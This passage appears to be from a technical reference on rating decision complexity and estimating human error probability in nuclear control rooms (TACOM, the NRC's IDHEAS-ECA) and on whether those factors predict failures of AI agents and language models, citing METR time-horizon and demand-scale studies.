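When only one option is workable, the choice is simple but there is no fallback. If the valve on the leaking line has jammed and cutting output would not stop the leak, the supervisor has to shut the plant down. She has nothing to compare, so the difficulty moves from choosing to understanding the situation. She must be sure that the valve has jammed, because if she is wrong, she will miss the better option. If the shutdown system has failed too, she has to invent a response, and her decision becomes creative.

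Similar options can slow a decision without making it important. Klein gives the example of a student choosing a college, who can compare only a few features, such as class sizes and how pleasant the campus was on the day of the visit. If no college stands out on these, the student may as well pick one, because the things that will matter most are unknown and more analysis will not help. The supervisor, however, cannot pick arbitrarily between two procedures that look equally good but would damage different parts of the plant.

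### A rule for rating options

The following rule is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has tested it. The assessor lists the options, removes any that would fail or that the person could not complete in time, and gives the decision three marks:

| Mark | Number of workable options | Similarity of the best two | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One | One is clearly better, or both lead to nearly the same result | The person can switch later at little cost |
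| 1 | Two to four | Each is better on a different goal, and one goal clearly comes first | Switching is possible but costly |
| 2 | Five or more | Each is better on a different goal, and neither goal clearly comes first | Switching is impossible |
| 3 | None | – | – |

A decision with no options gets the highest mark for number because the person has to create an option before judging it. The boundary at five is a rough guess that falls between Payne's sets of two and six. If some options are harder to reverse than others, the assessor rates the least reversible one that the person might reasonably choose.

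Four decisions show how the marks work:

| Decision | Number | Similarity | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing one of 24 jams | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Choosing a procedure for the leak | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Taking off late with windshear possible | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Destination closed and alternate in fog | 3 | – | 2 |

The leak gets 1 for reversibility because the plant can restart after a shutdown, although Klein notes that restarting a large petrochemical plant may take several days. The jams have the most options but are the easiest of the four decisions. Adding up the marks would hide such differences, and there is no evidence for how to weight them, so the assessor should report each mark separately.

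The weakest part of the rule is the word "workable". Two assessors may disagree about whether a landing in fog is possible, and their marks for number would then differ by three. They should write down why they removed each option. The same applies when an AI system removes options before a person sees them. If the system considers twelve procedures and displays three, choosing from the display gets a mark of 1, but verifying that the system rejected the right nine gets a 2 because the person must consider all twelve.

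## Turning complexity into an error probability in nuclear power

The marks for time and options help an assessor rank decisions, but they don't estimate how often people will fail at them. Nuclear analysts need that estimate because they calculate a plant's accident risk from the failure rates of its pumps, valves and staff. For staff, they use the human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task under stated conditions.

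Two methods from the nuclear industry deal with complexity in detail. TACOM, developed in South Korea, scores the complexity of a written emergency procedure. IDHEAS-ECA, developed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), converts complexity and other conditions into an error probability.

### Five measures of a written procedure

Jinkyun Park and Wondea Jung of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute developed TACOM, short for "task complexity", for the procedures that control room crews follow in an emergency. It has five sub-measures:

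| Sub-measure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Step information complexity (SIC) | How much information the crew must handle |
| Step size complexity (SSC) | How many actions the crew must carry out |
| Step logic complexity (SLC) | How tangled the order of the actions is |
| Abstraction hierarchy complexity (AHC) | How much knowledge of the plant the crew needs, from single valves up to whole systems |
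| Engineering decision complexity (EDC) | How much the crew must work out for itself, for example when a step gives no exact limit |

The first two are close to Wood's component complexity and the third to his coordinative complexity. None corresponds to dynamic complexity, because the text of a procedure stays the same while the plant changes.

The analyst draws the procedure as a set of graphs, with points for actions or pieces of information and lines for the connections between them. The score for each graph is its entropy, which measures how varied the points are. The analyst sorts the points into classes and works out the share p of points in each class:

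H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

If every point belongs to one class, H is zero. It rises as the points spread over more classes.

For the logic measure, two points belong to the same class if they have the same number of lines coming in and the same number going out. Take two simple procedures for the leak, each with five steps:

- **Straight:** read the tank level → check the pump → close the valve → cut the output → confirm that the level is steady
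- **Branching:** read the tank level → check the pump → close the valve if the pump is running, or cut the output if it is off → confirm that the level is steady

| Lines in and out | Steps in the straight version | Steps in the branching version |
|---|---|---|
| None in, one out | 1 | 1 |
| One in, one out | 3 | 2 |
| One in, two out | 0 | 1 |
| One in, none out | 1 | 0 |
| Two in, none out | 0 | 1 |
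| **Entropy** | **1.37** | **1.92** |

The branch raises the entropy from 1.37 to 1.92, although the number of steps is the same.

The logic measure falls as a straight list gets longer, so it would mislead an analyst who used it alone. A straight list of fifty steps has an entropy of only 0.28 because 48 of the steps share a class. The size measure corrects for this by using a stricter test, which puts two steps in the same class only if they connect to the same neighbours. Each step in a long straight list then has its own class, and the entropy rises with length, from 2.32 for five steps to 3.32 for ten.

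TACOM combines the five sub-measures as a weighted distance:

TACOM = √(w₁SIC² + w₂SSC² + w₃SLC² + w₄AHC² + w₅EDC²)

Because the sub-measures are squared, one very high score raises the total more than several moderate ones. With equal weights of 0.2, a procedure that scores 3 on all five sub-measures has a total of 3, while one that scores 2 on four of them and 7 on the fifth has a total of 3.6, even though both sets of scores add up to 15. Emphasizing high scores seems reasonable for emergencies, where a crew may manage many easy steps and then get stuck on a hard one.

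### Response times, workload and errors

Park and Jung compared TACOM scores with response times from crews at two plants. The crews handled a simulated steam generator tube rupture, in which a burst tube lets reactor coolant leak into the steam system. In both sets of data, crews took longer on tasks with higher scores. In a separate test, 18 operators used a questionnaire based on Hart and Staveland's scheme to rate the workload of 23 emergency tasks, and their ratings also rose with the TACOM scores.

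Neither the response times nor the workload ratings measure how often crews failed. Some correlation between TACOM scores and response times was almost inevitable, because TACOM counts actions and a procedure with more actions takes longer to carry out even if every action is easy. The response times are therefore weaker evidence than they look. The workload ratings are less open to this objection, but a task can feel demanding and still produce few errors.

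In 2013, Luca Podofillini, Jinkyun Park and Vinh Dang ran a more direct test, using TACOM to score five tasks from an international simulator study that had estimated how often crews failed. The scores rose with the error probabilities, and tasks of similar difficulty mostly had similar scores. But there were only five tasks and the probabilities were very uncertain, so the data couldn't support a reliable curve for converting a TACOM score into an error probability.

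TACOM also needs a written procedure to score, so it cannot score the supervisor's choice among three procedures unless the plant has written down how to choose. A procedure's score stays the same if she is tired, inexperienced or working with a misleading display. An assessor could use TACOM to compare two drafts of the same procedure, but needs another method to estimate how often a particular crew will fail.

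### Why the US regulator built a new method

Researchers had developed about fifty methods for estimating human error by the time the NRC set out to build its own. In 2006 the agency's commissioners asked for either a single method or guidance on when to use each. Many of the older methods lacked a strong basis in data, according to *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft report by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra on the evidence behind the new method. The resulting uncertainty was sometimes large enough to make regulatory decisions less reliable. The older methods also had little data on digital controls or on the portable equipment that plants now keep for extreme emergencies.

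The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, sets out the method in full. Its designers started from a more general framework with failure modes at three levels of detail, which would have taken analysts a lot of time to apply. They kept only the top level and merged conditions with similar effects so that an analyst could quickly explore "what if" questions. The method is therefore practical, but quite different situations can fall under the same table entry.

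### Eight steps

1. Describe the scenario, including a timeline and the conditions that help or hinder people.
2. Define the human failure and identify the critical tasks. The whole action fails if any critical task fails.
3. Decide which of the five cognitive functions, such as detection or decision-making, each critical task requires.
4. Identify the conditions that could make each function fail.
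5. Calculate the probability of failure from those conditions, assuming that there is enough time.
6. Calculate the probability of running out of time.
7. Combine the two probabilities.
8. Examine the uncertainties, vary the doubtful assumptions, check whether one failure makes another more likely, and record the results.

The first three steps involve no arithmetic but can change the estimated error probability considerably. Suppose an analyst estimates a 3% chance of failure for one critical task, then splits the task in two and assigns both halves the same conditions. Each half also gets a 3% chance of failure, so the combined probability rises to 1 − 0.97 × 0.97, or 5.9%, even though the supervisor's work has not changed. The NRC advises analysts to begin with a single critical task and divide it only when different conditions apply to different parts.

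Each probability also assumes that the earlier functions succeeded. The probability for decision-making is the chance of making a wrong choice after detecting the right cues and understanding them correctly. An analyst who blames a wrong choice on a misread gauge should therefore record it as a failure of detection.

### Base probabilities

A performance-influencing factor is a condition that raises or lowers the human error probability. IDHEAS-ECA has twenty, and three of them set the base probability: how familiar the scenario is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. The tables list several degrees or types of each factor, with a separate probability for each cognitive function.

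These are the entries for the complexity of decision-making:

| Type of decision | Base error probability |
|---|---|
| Integrating a few cues to move to another part of a procedure | 0.0045 |
| Unclear or intermingled criteria | 0.01 |
| Choosing among several strategies or procedures by integrating multiple cues | 0.012 |
| Several goals that are hard to rank | 0.033 |
| Developing a strategy or plan | 0.05 |
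| Combining expertise from people who may have different information or a different understanding | 0.1 |
| Competing or conflicting goals | 0.14 |
| Integrating many types of cue with complex logic | 0.17 |

The last error probability is 38 times the first. The order broadly agrees with the cockpit scheme, in that developing a plan is riskier than choosing an existing one. But conflicting goals have an error probability nearly three times that of developing a plan, whereas Orasanu and Martin suggested that creative decisions may be the hardest.

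A straightforward choice adds nothing to the base probability. If familiarity and information add nothing either, the analyst uses a minimum error probability of 0.001 for decision-making, understanding or coordination between teams, and 0.0001 for detection or carrying out an action. The NRC treats these as the lowest error rates a crew can achieve with supervision and colleagues checking its work.

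The three factors combine as separate chances of failure:

base = 1 − (1 − familiarity) × (1 − information) × (1 − complexity)

This is the probability that at least one of the three causes an error, if they act independently. When the three individual probabilities are small, it is close to their sum.

Poor information and unfamiliarity can each raise the error probability more than complexity does. For decision-making, the information entry is 0.3 when key information is misleading, and the familiarity entry is also 0.3 for an extremely rare event such as the Fukushima accident. Both exceed the highest complexity entry. On these figures, the crew of the Vincennes would have had a high base probability of error even if their choice had been simple.

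### Multiplying weights

The other 17 factors raise the base probability through weights. A weight of 1 means no effect and a weight of 2 doubles the probability. Some of the weights for decision-making are:

| Condition | Weight |
|---|---|
| Felt time pressure | 1.15 |
| Moderate interruption | 1.5 |
| Inexperienced operator | 3 |
| Ambiguous or confusing procedure | 5 |
| Procedure that does not match the situation | 17 |
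| No guidance to look for confirming data when the data may mislead | 30 |
| Poor prioritising or scheduling of work | 50 |

When several conditions apply, the analyst adds the extra part of each weight and then multiplies:

error probability = base × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] ÷ recovery factor

The recovery factor is 1 unless someone has a realistic chance to notice the error and correct it. That requires a signal that something is wrong, a person watching for it, a way to return to the failed step and enough time. The NRC offers no standard values above 1, and warns that much of the data comes from people who were already checking their own or each other's work. An analyst who divides the error probability by 2 because someone will probably notice the error may therefore be counting the same check twice.

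### A worked calculation

In the leak emergency, the supervisor chooses among three procedures by integrating several cues, which has a complexity entry of 0.012. Two of her readings may be out of date by the time she uses them, so her information counts as slightly unreliable, with an entry of 0.01 in the tables. Suppose she has practised this emergency often, so familiarity adds nothing, and a phone call causes a moderate interruption while she is choosing. Similar supervisors need six minutes on average, with a standard deviation of two minutes, and she has ten.

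| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 1 − (1 − 0.012) × (1 − 0.01) | 0.0219 |
| After interruption | base × 1.5 | 0.0328 |
| Running out of time | chance that a normal variable with mean 6 and standard deviation 2 exceeds 10 | 0.0228 |
| Total | 1 − (1 − 0.0328) × (1 − 0.0228) | 0.055 |

She would fail about once in 18 such emergencies, counting only bad or late choices. A full analysis would add the chances that she misses a cue, misunderstands the situation or carries out the procedure incorrectly.

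When more than one weight applies, the result depends on how they are combined. If the supervisor is also inexperienced, with a weight of 3, the combined weight is 1 + 0.5 + 2 = 3.5 and her chance of choosing badly is 0.077. Multiplying 1.5 by 3 instead would give a combined weight of 4.5 and a chance of 0.098.

A different reading of the decision would change the error probability more than either weight does. She wants both to protect the plant and to keep it running. If the analyst judges that these goals conflict and uses 0.14 instead of 0.012, the base probability becomes 0.149 and the interruption raises it to 0.22, nearly seven times the original 0.0328. This increase comes from one judgement about whether safety clearly comes first, which the plant could settle by stating in its instructions that it does.

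### The chance of running out of time

The time ratio in this example is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6, so a supervisor of average speed has time to spare. Supervisors still run out of time in about one emergency in 44, because some are much slower than average.

If both the time needed and the time available follow a normal distribution, the probability is:

P(late) = 1 − Φ[(mean available − mean needed) ÷ √(SD² available + SD² needed)]

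Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the chance that a value is less than a given number of standard deviations above the mean, and SD is the standard deviation. When ten minutes are available, the term in brackets is (10 − 6) ÷ 2 = 2, and the probability is 0.0228.

The NRC gives two reasons to regard a figure like this as too low. One is that the time available is rarely fixed, because it depends on how quickly the plant deteriorates and when the alarm sounds. If the time available averages ten minutes with a standard deviation of one minute, the probability rises to 0.037.

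Completion times are also rarely symmetrical, because most crews finish at around the same time but a few take far longer. Researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory found that a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow times, best fitted data on operators. With a lognormal distribution that has the same mean of six minutes and standard deviation of two, the chance of needing more than ten minutes is 0.041, and the supervisor's total rises from 0.055 to 0.073.

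An example from the NRC shows how sensitive the result can be. Half of the crews finish an action within 20 minutes and 95% within 24. The time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35. The calculation uses a lognormal distribution for the time needed and tries several for the time available:

| Distribution of time available | Probability of running out |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 30 minutes | 0.00013 |
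| Lognormal | 0.0029 |
| Gamma | 0.0029 |
| Normal | 0.0059 |
| Weibull | 0.025 |

The highest result is about 190 times the lowest, even though every row uses the same typical time. The distributions differ mainly in how often the time available is unusually short, which is what analysts are least likely to have data on. An assessor who reports one of these results should report the others too.

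The method also distinguishes a shortage of time from felt time pressure. It calculates the probability of running out of time by assuming that people work at a normal pace. In the other half of the calculation, it weights a sense of urgency at 1.15 for decision-making and 3 for carrying out an action. With these weights, urgency triples the supervisor's chance of turning the wrong valve but raises her chance of choosing the wrong procedure by only 15%.

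Analysts can easily underestimate the time needed. It has to include the time the plant takes to respond, as well as the time people take to act. If success means bringing the pressure below a certain value, the time needed runs until the pressure falls below that value, which may be long after the supervisor has opened the valve.

### Eleven signals and other boundaries

The probabilities look precise, but some depend on where an analyst draws a line. For detection with many competing signals, the entries are:

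| Number of signals | Base error probability |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 7 | 0.003 |
| 7–11 | 0.01 |
| 11–20 | 0.1 |
| More than 20 | 0.3 |

The table puts eleven signals in two bands, whose error probabilities differ tenfold. Suppose the supervisor had eleven signals to read and the phone call came after she had read them, so that its weight applied only to her choice. Adding detection to the earlier calculation then gives a total error probability of 0.064 with the lower band and 0.15 with the upper one. Two analysts using the same table could therefore reach totals for the whole emergency that differ by more than a factor of two.

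The leak has twelve indications, which puts it in the upper band if all of them compete for her attention. But ten hold steady, so an analyst could argue that only a few compete, which would reduce the detection entry from 0.1 to 0.003. Rules for counting cues, such as those of Salimzadeh and colleagues, would not settle this, because they include everything the person must take in. The software that accompanies the method lets analysts choose a point between the listed levels of some factors, which can soften the jump between bands, but they still have to justify the point they choose.

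The entries for understanding include a better measure of what the supervisor has to do. They give an error probability of 0.02 when a person must consider two relationships together, 0.045 for three, 0.1 for four and 0.3 for more. The count includes only relationships that the person cannot treat as a single unit, so the analyst needs to know who will be on shift before using the table. This measure fits the work of Beckmann and Goode and of Chen and colleagues on how much a person must consider at once.

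### Placeholder weights

Some of the weights do not come from measured error rates. The NRC used a weight of 1.1 where studies suggested that a condition harms performance but gave no numbers, and 1.2 where studies had measured performance in a way that its staff could not convert into error rates. The NRC acknowledges that the true effects may be larger or smaller.

Every weight for staffing is 1.1, so the heading an analyst chooses for a condition can affect the error probability more than the condition itself. Recording under staffing that the key decision-maker lacks the knowledge to make the decision raises the probability by 10%, while recording an inexperienced operator under the training heading triples it. Similarly, the lack of a colleague to check for errors of detection has a weight of 1.1 under staffing, but a lack of effective checking has a weight of 10 under work processes.

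The largest weight in the table for decision-making, 50 for poor prioritising, comes from three experts' estimates rather than from measurement. The NRC requires analysts who use it to document the uncertainty. Poor prioritising may well cause many errors, but an analyst should check whether a conclusion still holds with a weight of 5 or 10.

The formula can give results above 1. A decision with conflicting goals and a procedure that does not match the situation scores 0.14 × 17 = 2.4, which cannot be a probability, so an analyst can only read it as near-certain failure. Large weights seem least trustworthy for the hard decisions where good estimates matter most, and most trustworthy when the base probability is small.

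Tests of the whole method have been limited. In 2019 six analysts used the software to estimate the probability of errors in using portable equipment, but they skipped describing the scenario and defining the tasks. The NRC states that this exercise neither verified nor validated the method. It showed that people can use the tables to produce a number, but not how much analysts' results differ when they do all eight steps.

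### Adding or multiplying

The NRC paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine how the formula separates base factors from weights and how it combines the terms within each group. In *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier methods and interviewed eight people who had developed or studied them.

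None of the methods that Baweja and colleagues discussed with their developers separates base factors from weights as IDHEAS-ECA does. The developers agreed that some factors matter more than others, but had not given those factors a different mathematical role. The separation affects the calculated error probability, because two base factors roughly add to each other while a weight multiplies them both. Baweja and colleagues conclude that the existing evidence neither supports the separation nor rules it out.

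Most earlier methods multiply their factors, whereas IDHEAS-ECA adds its weights. SPAR-H, a widely used method, multiplies eight factors, and its result can also exceed 1. The developers told Baweja and colleagues that multiplying was largely a matter of convention. The papers that had investigated the question tended to favour adding.

The disagreement is about whether one condition changes the effect of another. In the supervisor's case, adding means the phone call raises her chance of a bad choice by 0.011 whether or not she is experienced, whereas multiplying means the call raises an inexperienced supervisor's chance by 0.033, three times as much. If inexperienced supervisors lose their place more easily when someone interrupts them, multiplying will be more accurate.

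Nearly all the developers believed that factors affect one another, although most of their methods treat them as independent. This belief fits poorly with the papers that favour adding. Baweja and colleagues recommend experiments that vary three factors together, because reviewing more of the existing literature cannot settle the question. Until someone runs them, an assessor could calculate the result both ways. For the inexperienced supervisor, 0.077 and 0.098 would probably lead to the same decision about training, but the two results can differ much more when several weights are large.

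### Combining data and estimating uncertainty

The numbers in the tables come from plant records, simulator training, laboratory experiments and other studies. Xing and colleagues sorted this evidence into 27 tables. To turn it into single values, NRC staff gave the most weight to operating data from nuclear plants and the least to laboratory experiments with students, and they filled gaps with interpolation and judgement. The NRC would like to replace this method with Bayesian statistics, which start from a range of plausible values and narrow it as data arrive. It has a programme to collect results from operators' simulator training, and organisations elsewhere, including the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, run similar ones.

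Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026) tried out this approach in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors* to learn how much uncertainty a shortage of data adds, particularly for new reactors with more automation. They built a simplified version of the formula with two base factors and two weights, and made up 21 rows of data to resemble the NRC's. Each row gives the number of errors and attempts, such as 2 errors in 100 attempts, along with the conditions. A computer then searched for all the combinations of probabilities and weights that could plausibly have produced those errors.

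This lets the analyst combine studies that tested different things. One row may reflect a single base factor, while another reflects two base factors and a weight together. The calculation uses both rows to produce a range for each number in the formula.

In three example cases, the 95th percentile of the error probability was between 1.9 and 3.6 times the 5th percentile. Radziszewski and Sakurahara found that this ratio could reach 5 to 10 where a condition had fewer than three rows of data. If the range extends by the same factor above and below the supervisor's error probability of 0.0328, a ratio of 3.6 gives a range of about 0.017 to 0.062, and a ratio of 10 gives about 0.010 to 0.10.

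Radziszewski and Sakurahara point out that these ranges are preliminary, because the data are artificial and the formula is simplified. The ranges are probably also too narrow, because the calculation used only weights between 1 and 5, whereas the NRC's tables include weights of 17, 30 and 50. The calculation also assumed that the form of the formula was correct, so the ranges don't reflect any doubt about whether to add or multiply. However, the study may overstate the uncertainty in another way, because it started by treating every permitted value as equally likely, and the NRC suggests that experts usually know more than that.

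The lack of data matters most in digital control rooms. Radziszewski and Sakurahara note that the NRC's database comes mainly from conventional reactors, and that automation may lead operators to fail in ways the database hardly covers. They looked for studies from 2020 to 2025 on human error in microreactors (very small reactors) and found eight that analysed it quantitatively. Only one used a formal method, and it applied the base probabilities without adjusting for conditions.

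A plant with new digital displays could collect its own data, but rare errors take a long time to measure. If the true chance of choosing the wrong procedure is 0.03, a hundred simulated leaks will produce about three errors. If we assume before the simulations that every probability is equally likely, three errors in a hundred still leave a 90% range of about 0.014 to 0.075. The same analysis can help a plant decide what to simulate first by identifying the conditions whose missing data contribute most to the uncertainty.

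## Which factors carry over to an AI system

Plant staff can test an AI system directly on simulated leaks, but they still have to decide which versions of the leak to simulate and whether the results apply to the versions they left out. The factors in the human schemes can guide these decisions only if they also predict the AI system's failures.

Which factors carry over depends on the kind of AI system. A fixed classifier takes the same types of input every time and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "leak" or "no leak". A language model reads and writes text, so it could read a description of the twelve indications and recommend a procedure. An agent is usually a language model with tools that acts over many steps. It could query the sensors, check the plant's manual and close a valve.

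### The time a skilled human needs

One way to measure difficulty for AI is to time people on the same task. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, does this to compare agents. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest took seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, and others took eight hours or more. Professionals with about five years of experience attempted most of the tasks, and the average time of those who succeeded (a geometric mean) became the task's length. Each agent then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

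chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^β]

Here t is the task's length, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

Tasks that agents completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed 50% of the time (their 50% horizon). If the gap is fivefold, an agent with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes would succeed at 80% of 20-minute tasks and 20% of 500-minute tasks. Its failure rate would fall to 3%, the supervisor's chance of a bad choice, on tasks of about two minutes. The two-minute figure is only an extrapolation, because Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure success rates of 95% or more.

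*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a simple explanation for the curve: an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute the task would take a human. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR measured a wider gap, which suggests that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. The half-life paper also notes that AI systems can quickly do some tasks that take people a very long time, but struggle with some simple spatial tasks.

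Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists values from METR's data, gives a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours (95% range 2.7 to 10.4 hours) for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it added in May 2026. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Few of the tasks are that long, and researchers often had to estimate how long people would take on them. METR had logged no newer estimates by early October 2026, so in effect the method lacks tasks long enough to measure the strongest systems.

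The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its task set, the estimated horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

### Where human time stops predicting

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's curve adds the same amount of difficulty for each doubling of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the curve's shape from the data and found that human time predicts difficulty well over the whole range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. The supervisor's ten-minute decision falls within that interval. If the same pattern holds outside software, knowing that one emergency takes people five minutes and another takes twenty would do little to help predict which is harder for an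 agent.

They also found that an agent's repeated attempts at a task tend to end the same way. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but the actual figure was 83%. A 50% success rate therefore mostly means that the agent does some tasks reliably and others hardly ever. This differs from a human error probability, because a supervisor who fails once in 18 leaks may do well the next time the same leak happens, while an agent that fails on one version of the leak will probably fail on that version every time. Running the agent twice and comparing its answers is therefore a weak check.

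Outside software, the time a task takes a human seems to predict AI success less well. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) asked workers to judge AI responses to tasks from the labour market, and about 60% of the responses were of sufficient quality. On the paper's fitted curve, the success rate falls from 60% to 53% when tasks are ten times longer. On the METR-style curve in the earlier example, it would fall to 17%. The curves are only roughly comparable, because the paper's results pool several models and rely on workers' judgments instead of automatic scoring, but the difference is large.

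Whose time the assessor measures also matters. On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than its maintainers. The agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times and were worse than those predicted from the maintainers' times. For the leak, an assessor should therefore time a skilled operator who is new to the plant, not the supervisor who has run it for ten years.

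### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, which they expected to make real work harder than a test. Several resemble factors in the human schemes:

- the environment changes even if the agent does nothing
- the situation is novel
- the agent has to find out things it could not know in advance
- the task does not fully explain how to weigh competing aims
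- an early mistake may be impossible to undo
- the agent has no easy way to check its answer

A task scores one point for each factor present. Among tasks of the same length, the success rate fell by about 8 percentage points with each extra point, so an agent's success rate would be about 24 percentage points lower on a task that scored 5 than on one that scored 2. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas the researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

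These results support the human schemes in general but do not show which factors matter. The researchers tested the total rather than each factor, and they chose factors they already thought made tasks harder for the agents of the time. Agents improved about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones, so the 8-point penalty may not hold for later systems.

One of their experiments shows why an assessor should test even an obvious factor. In a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents, they gave the files meaningless names and made the instructions vaguer. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 improved from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had mentioned the "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, failed to find it because the document had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely.

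### Rated demand scales

The other approach is to rate what a task demands without timing anyone. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales for this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and spatial reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in public sources, and volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs.

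An assessor annotates a question by comparing it with written descriptions of each level, from 0 to 5 or above, with three example questions per level. For instance, a puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that was moved while she was away may score 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance of guessing wrong, such as 75% with four options. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, annotated 16,108 questions from 20 published tests. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people on a sample.

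The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that demand no higher level on any other scale. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2, which a single average score cannot show.

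The researchers trained a statistical model to predict the AI's chance of success from the 19 numbers. They measured its accuracy with the AUROC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher chance to a question the AI got right than to one it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The model averaged 0.84 on questions like those in the training data, 0.81 on new kinds of task and 0.75 on entirely new tests. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the question did equally well on familiar questions but worse on new kinds of task, at 0.79.

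An AUROC of 0.75 is high enough to help choose which emergencies to simulate, but too low to justify skipping the simulation. The most accurate model in the study, o1, answered 84% of the questions correctly, so the scales need harder questions to distinguish current systems. The scales also cover only text, and none accounts for a changing situation or a deadline. An assessor could use them to rate a written description of the leak, but would have to record the two changing values and the ten-minute deadline separately.

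*Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales, leaving out atypicality and volume, to choose a smaller set of test questions and reduce computation. Omitting them may be reasonable for comparing models on published tests, but a plant should keep atypicality because its equipment may be unlike anything in a public document.

### Human judgments of difficulty and AI errors

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024) compared AI errors with human expectations of difficulty. It tested models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting data. The models made more errors on questions that people expected to be hard, but even on the easiest questions people could not safely assume the answers were right. Newer models also gave wrong answers to many questions that older ones had avoided answering. The strongest model tested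 was GPT-4, so the error rates are out of date.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared people recruited online with GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The human score is the accuracy of the majority answer among several people:

| Set of questions | People | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 12.5% | 19.3% |
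| BIG-Bench (mixed reasoning) | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| SHADE-Arena (deception by AI agents) | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| QuALITY (long documents) | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| FACTS Search (finding facts) | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| SimpleQA Verified (short facts) | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 83.3% | 81.7% |

The order is similar in both columns, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. Human difficulty therefore predicts fairly well which kinds of question the model will most often get wrong, but it is less useful for individual questions. People were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of the items. If their errors were unrelated within each set, the accuracies in the table would imply about 12% (leaving out SimpleQA, as the researchers did). People and the model therefore miss the same questions somewhat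 more often than they would if their errors were unrelated.

An assessor can therefore rank types of emergency for a language model by how difficult people find them, but should not exempt a type from testing just because people find it easy. An error on an easy case can do as much harm as any other, and the person checking may not expect it.

### Cues and options

The number of cues hardly matters for a fixed classifier, which receives the same set of inputs for every decision. For language models, the kind of cue seems to matter more than the number. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) found that models made more errors on school mathematics problems as the number of clauses grew. Adding one clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer cut some models' accuracy by up to 65%. The ten steady indications in the control room could similarly distract a model. An assessor should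 therefore count irrelevant cues separately from those the decision requires.

More options make a classifier's task harder, particularly if the options are similar. In *What Does Classifying More Than 10,000 Image Categories Tell Us?* (2010), Deng and colleagues reported that accuracy fell as the number of categories rose and was lower when the categories were close in meaning. This agrees with evidence that both the number and similarity of options matter for humans.

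When a language model scores lower on questions with more options, some of the drop comes from guessing. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 70% with four options and 64% with ten, with no change in what it knows. The order of the options can also matter, because models favour certain option letters (Zheng et al., *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, 2024). An agent's options include its tools. *LongFuncEval* (Kate et al., 2025) found that giving models more tools to choose from lowered their performance by 7% to 85%, depending on the model.

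### Links between steps

Links are among the factors that carry over best to agents. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and each step depends on the one before, it completes 50 steps without error 61% of the time and 100 steps 37% of the time. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better.

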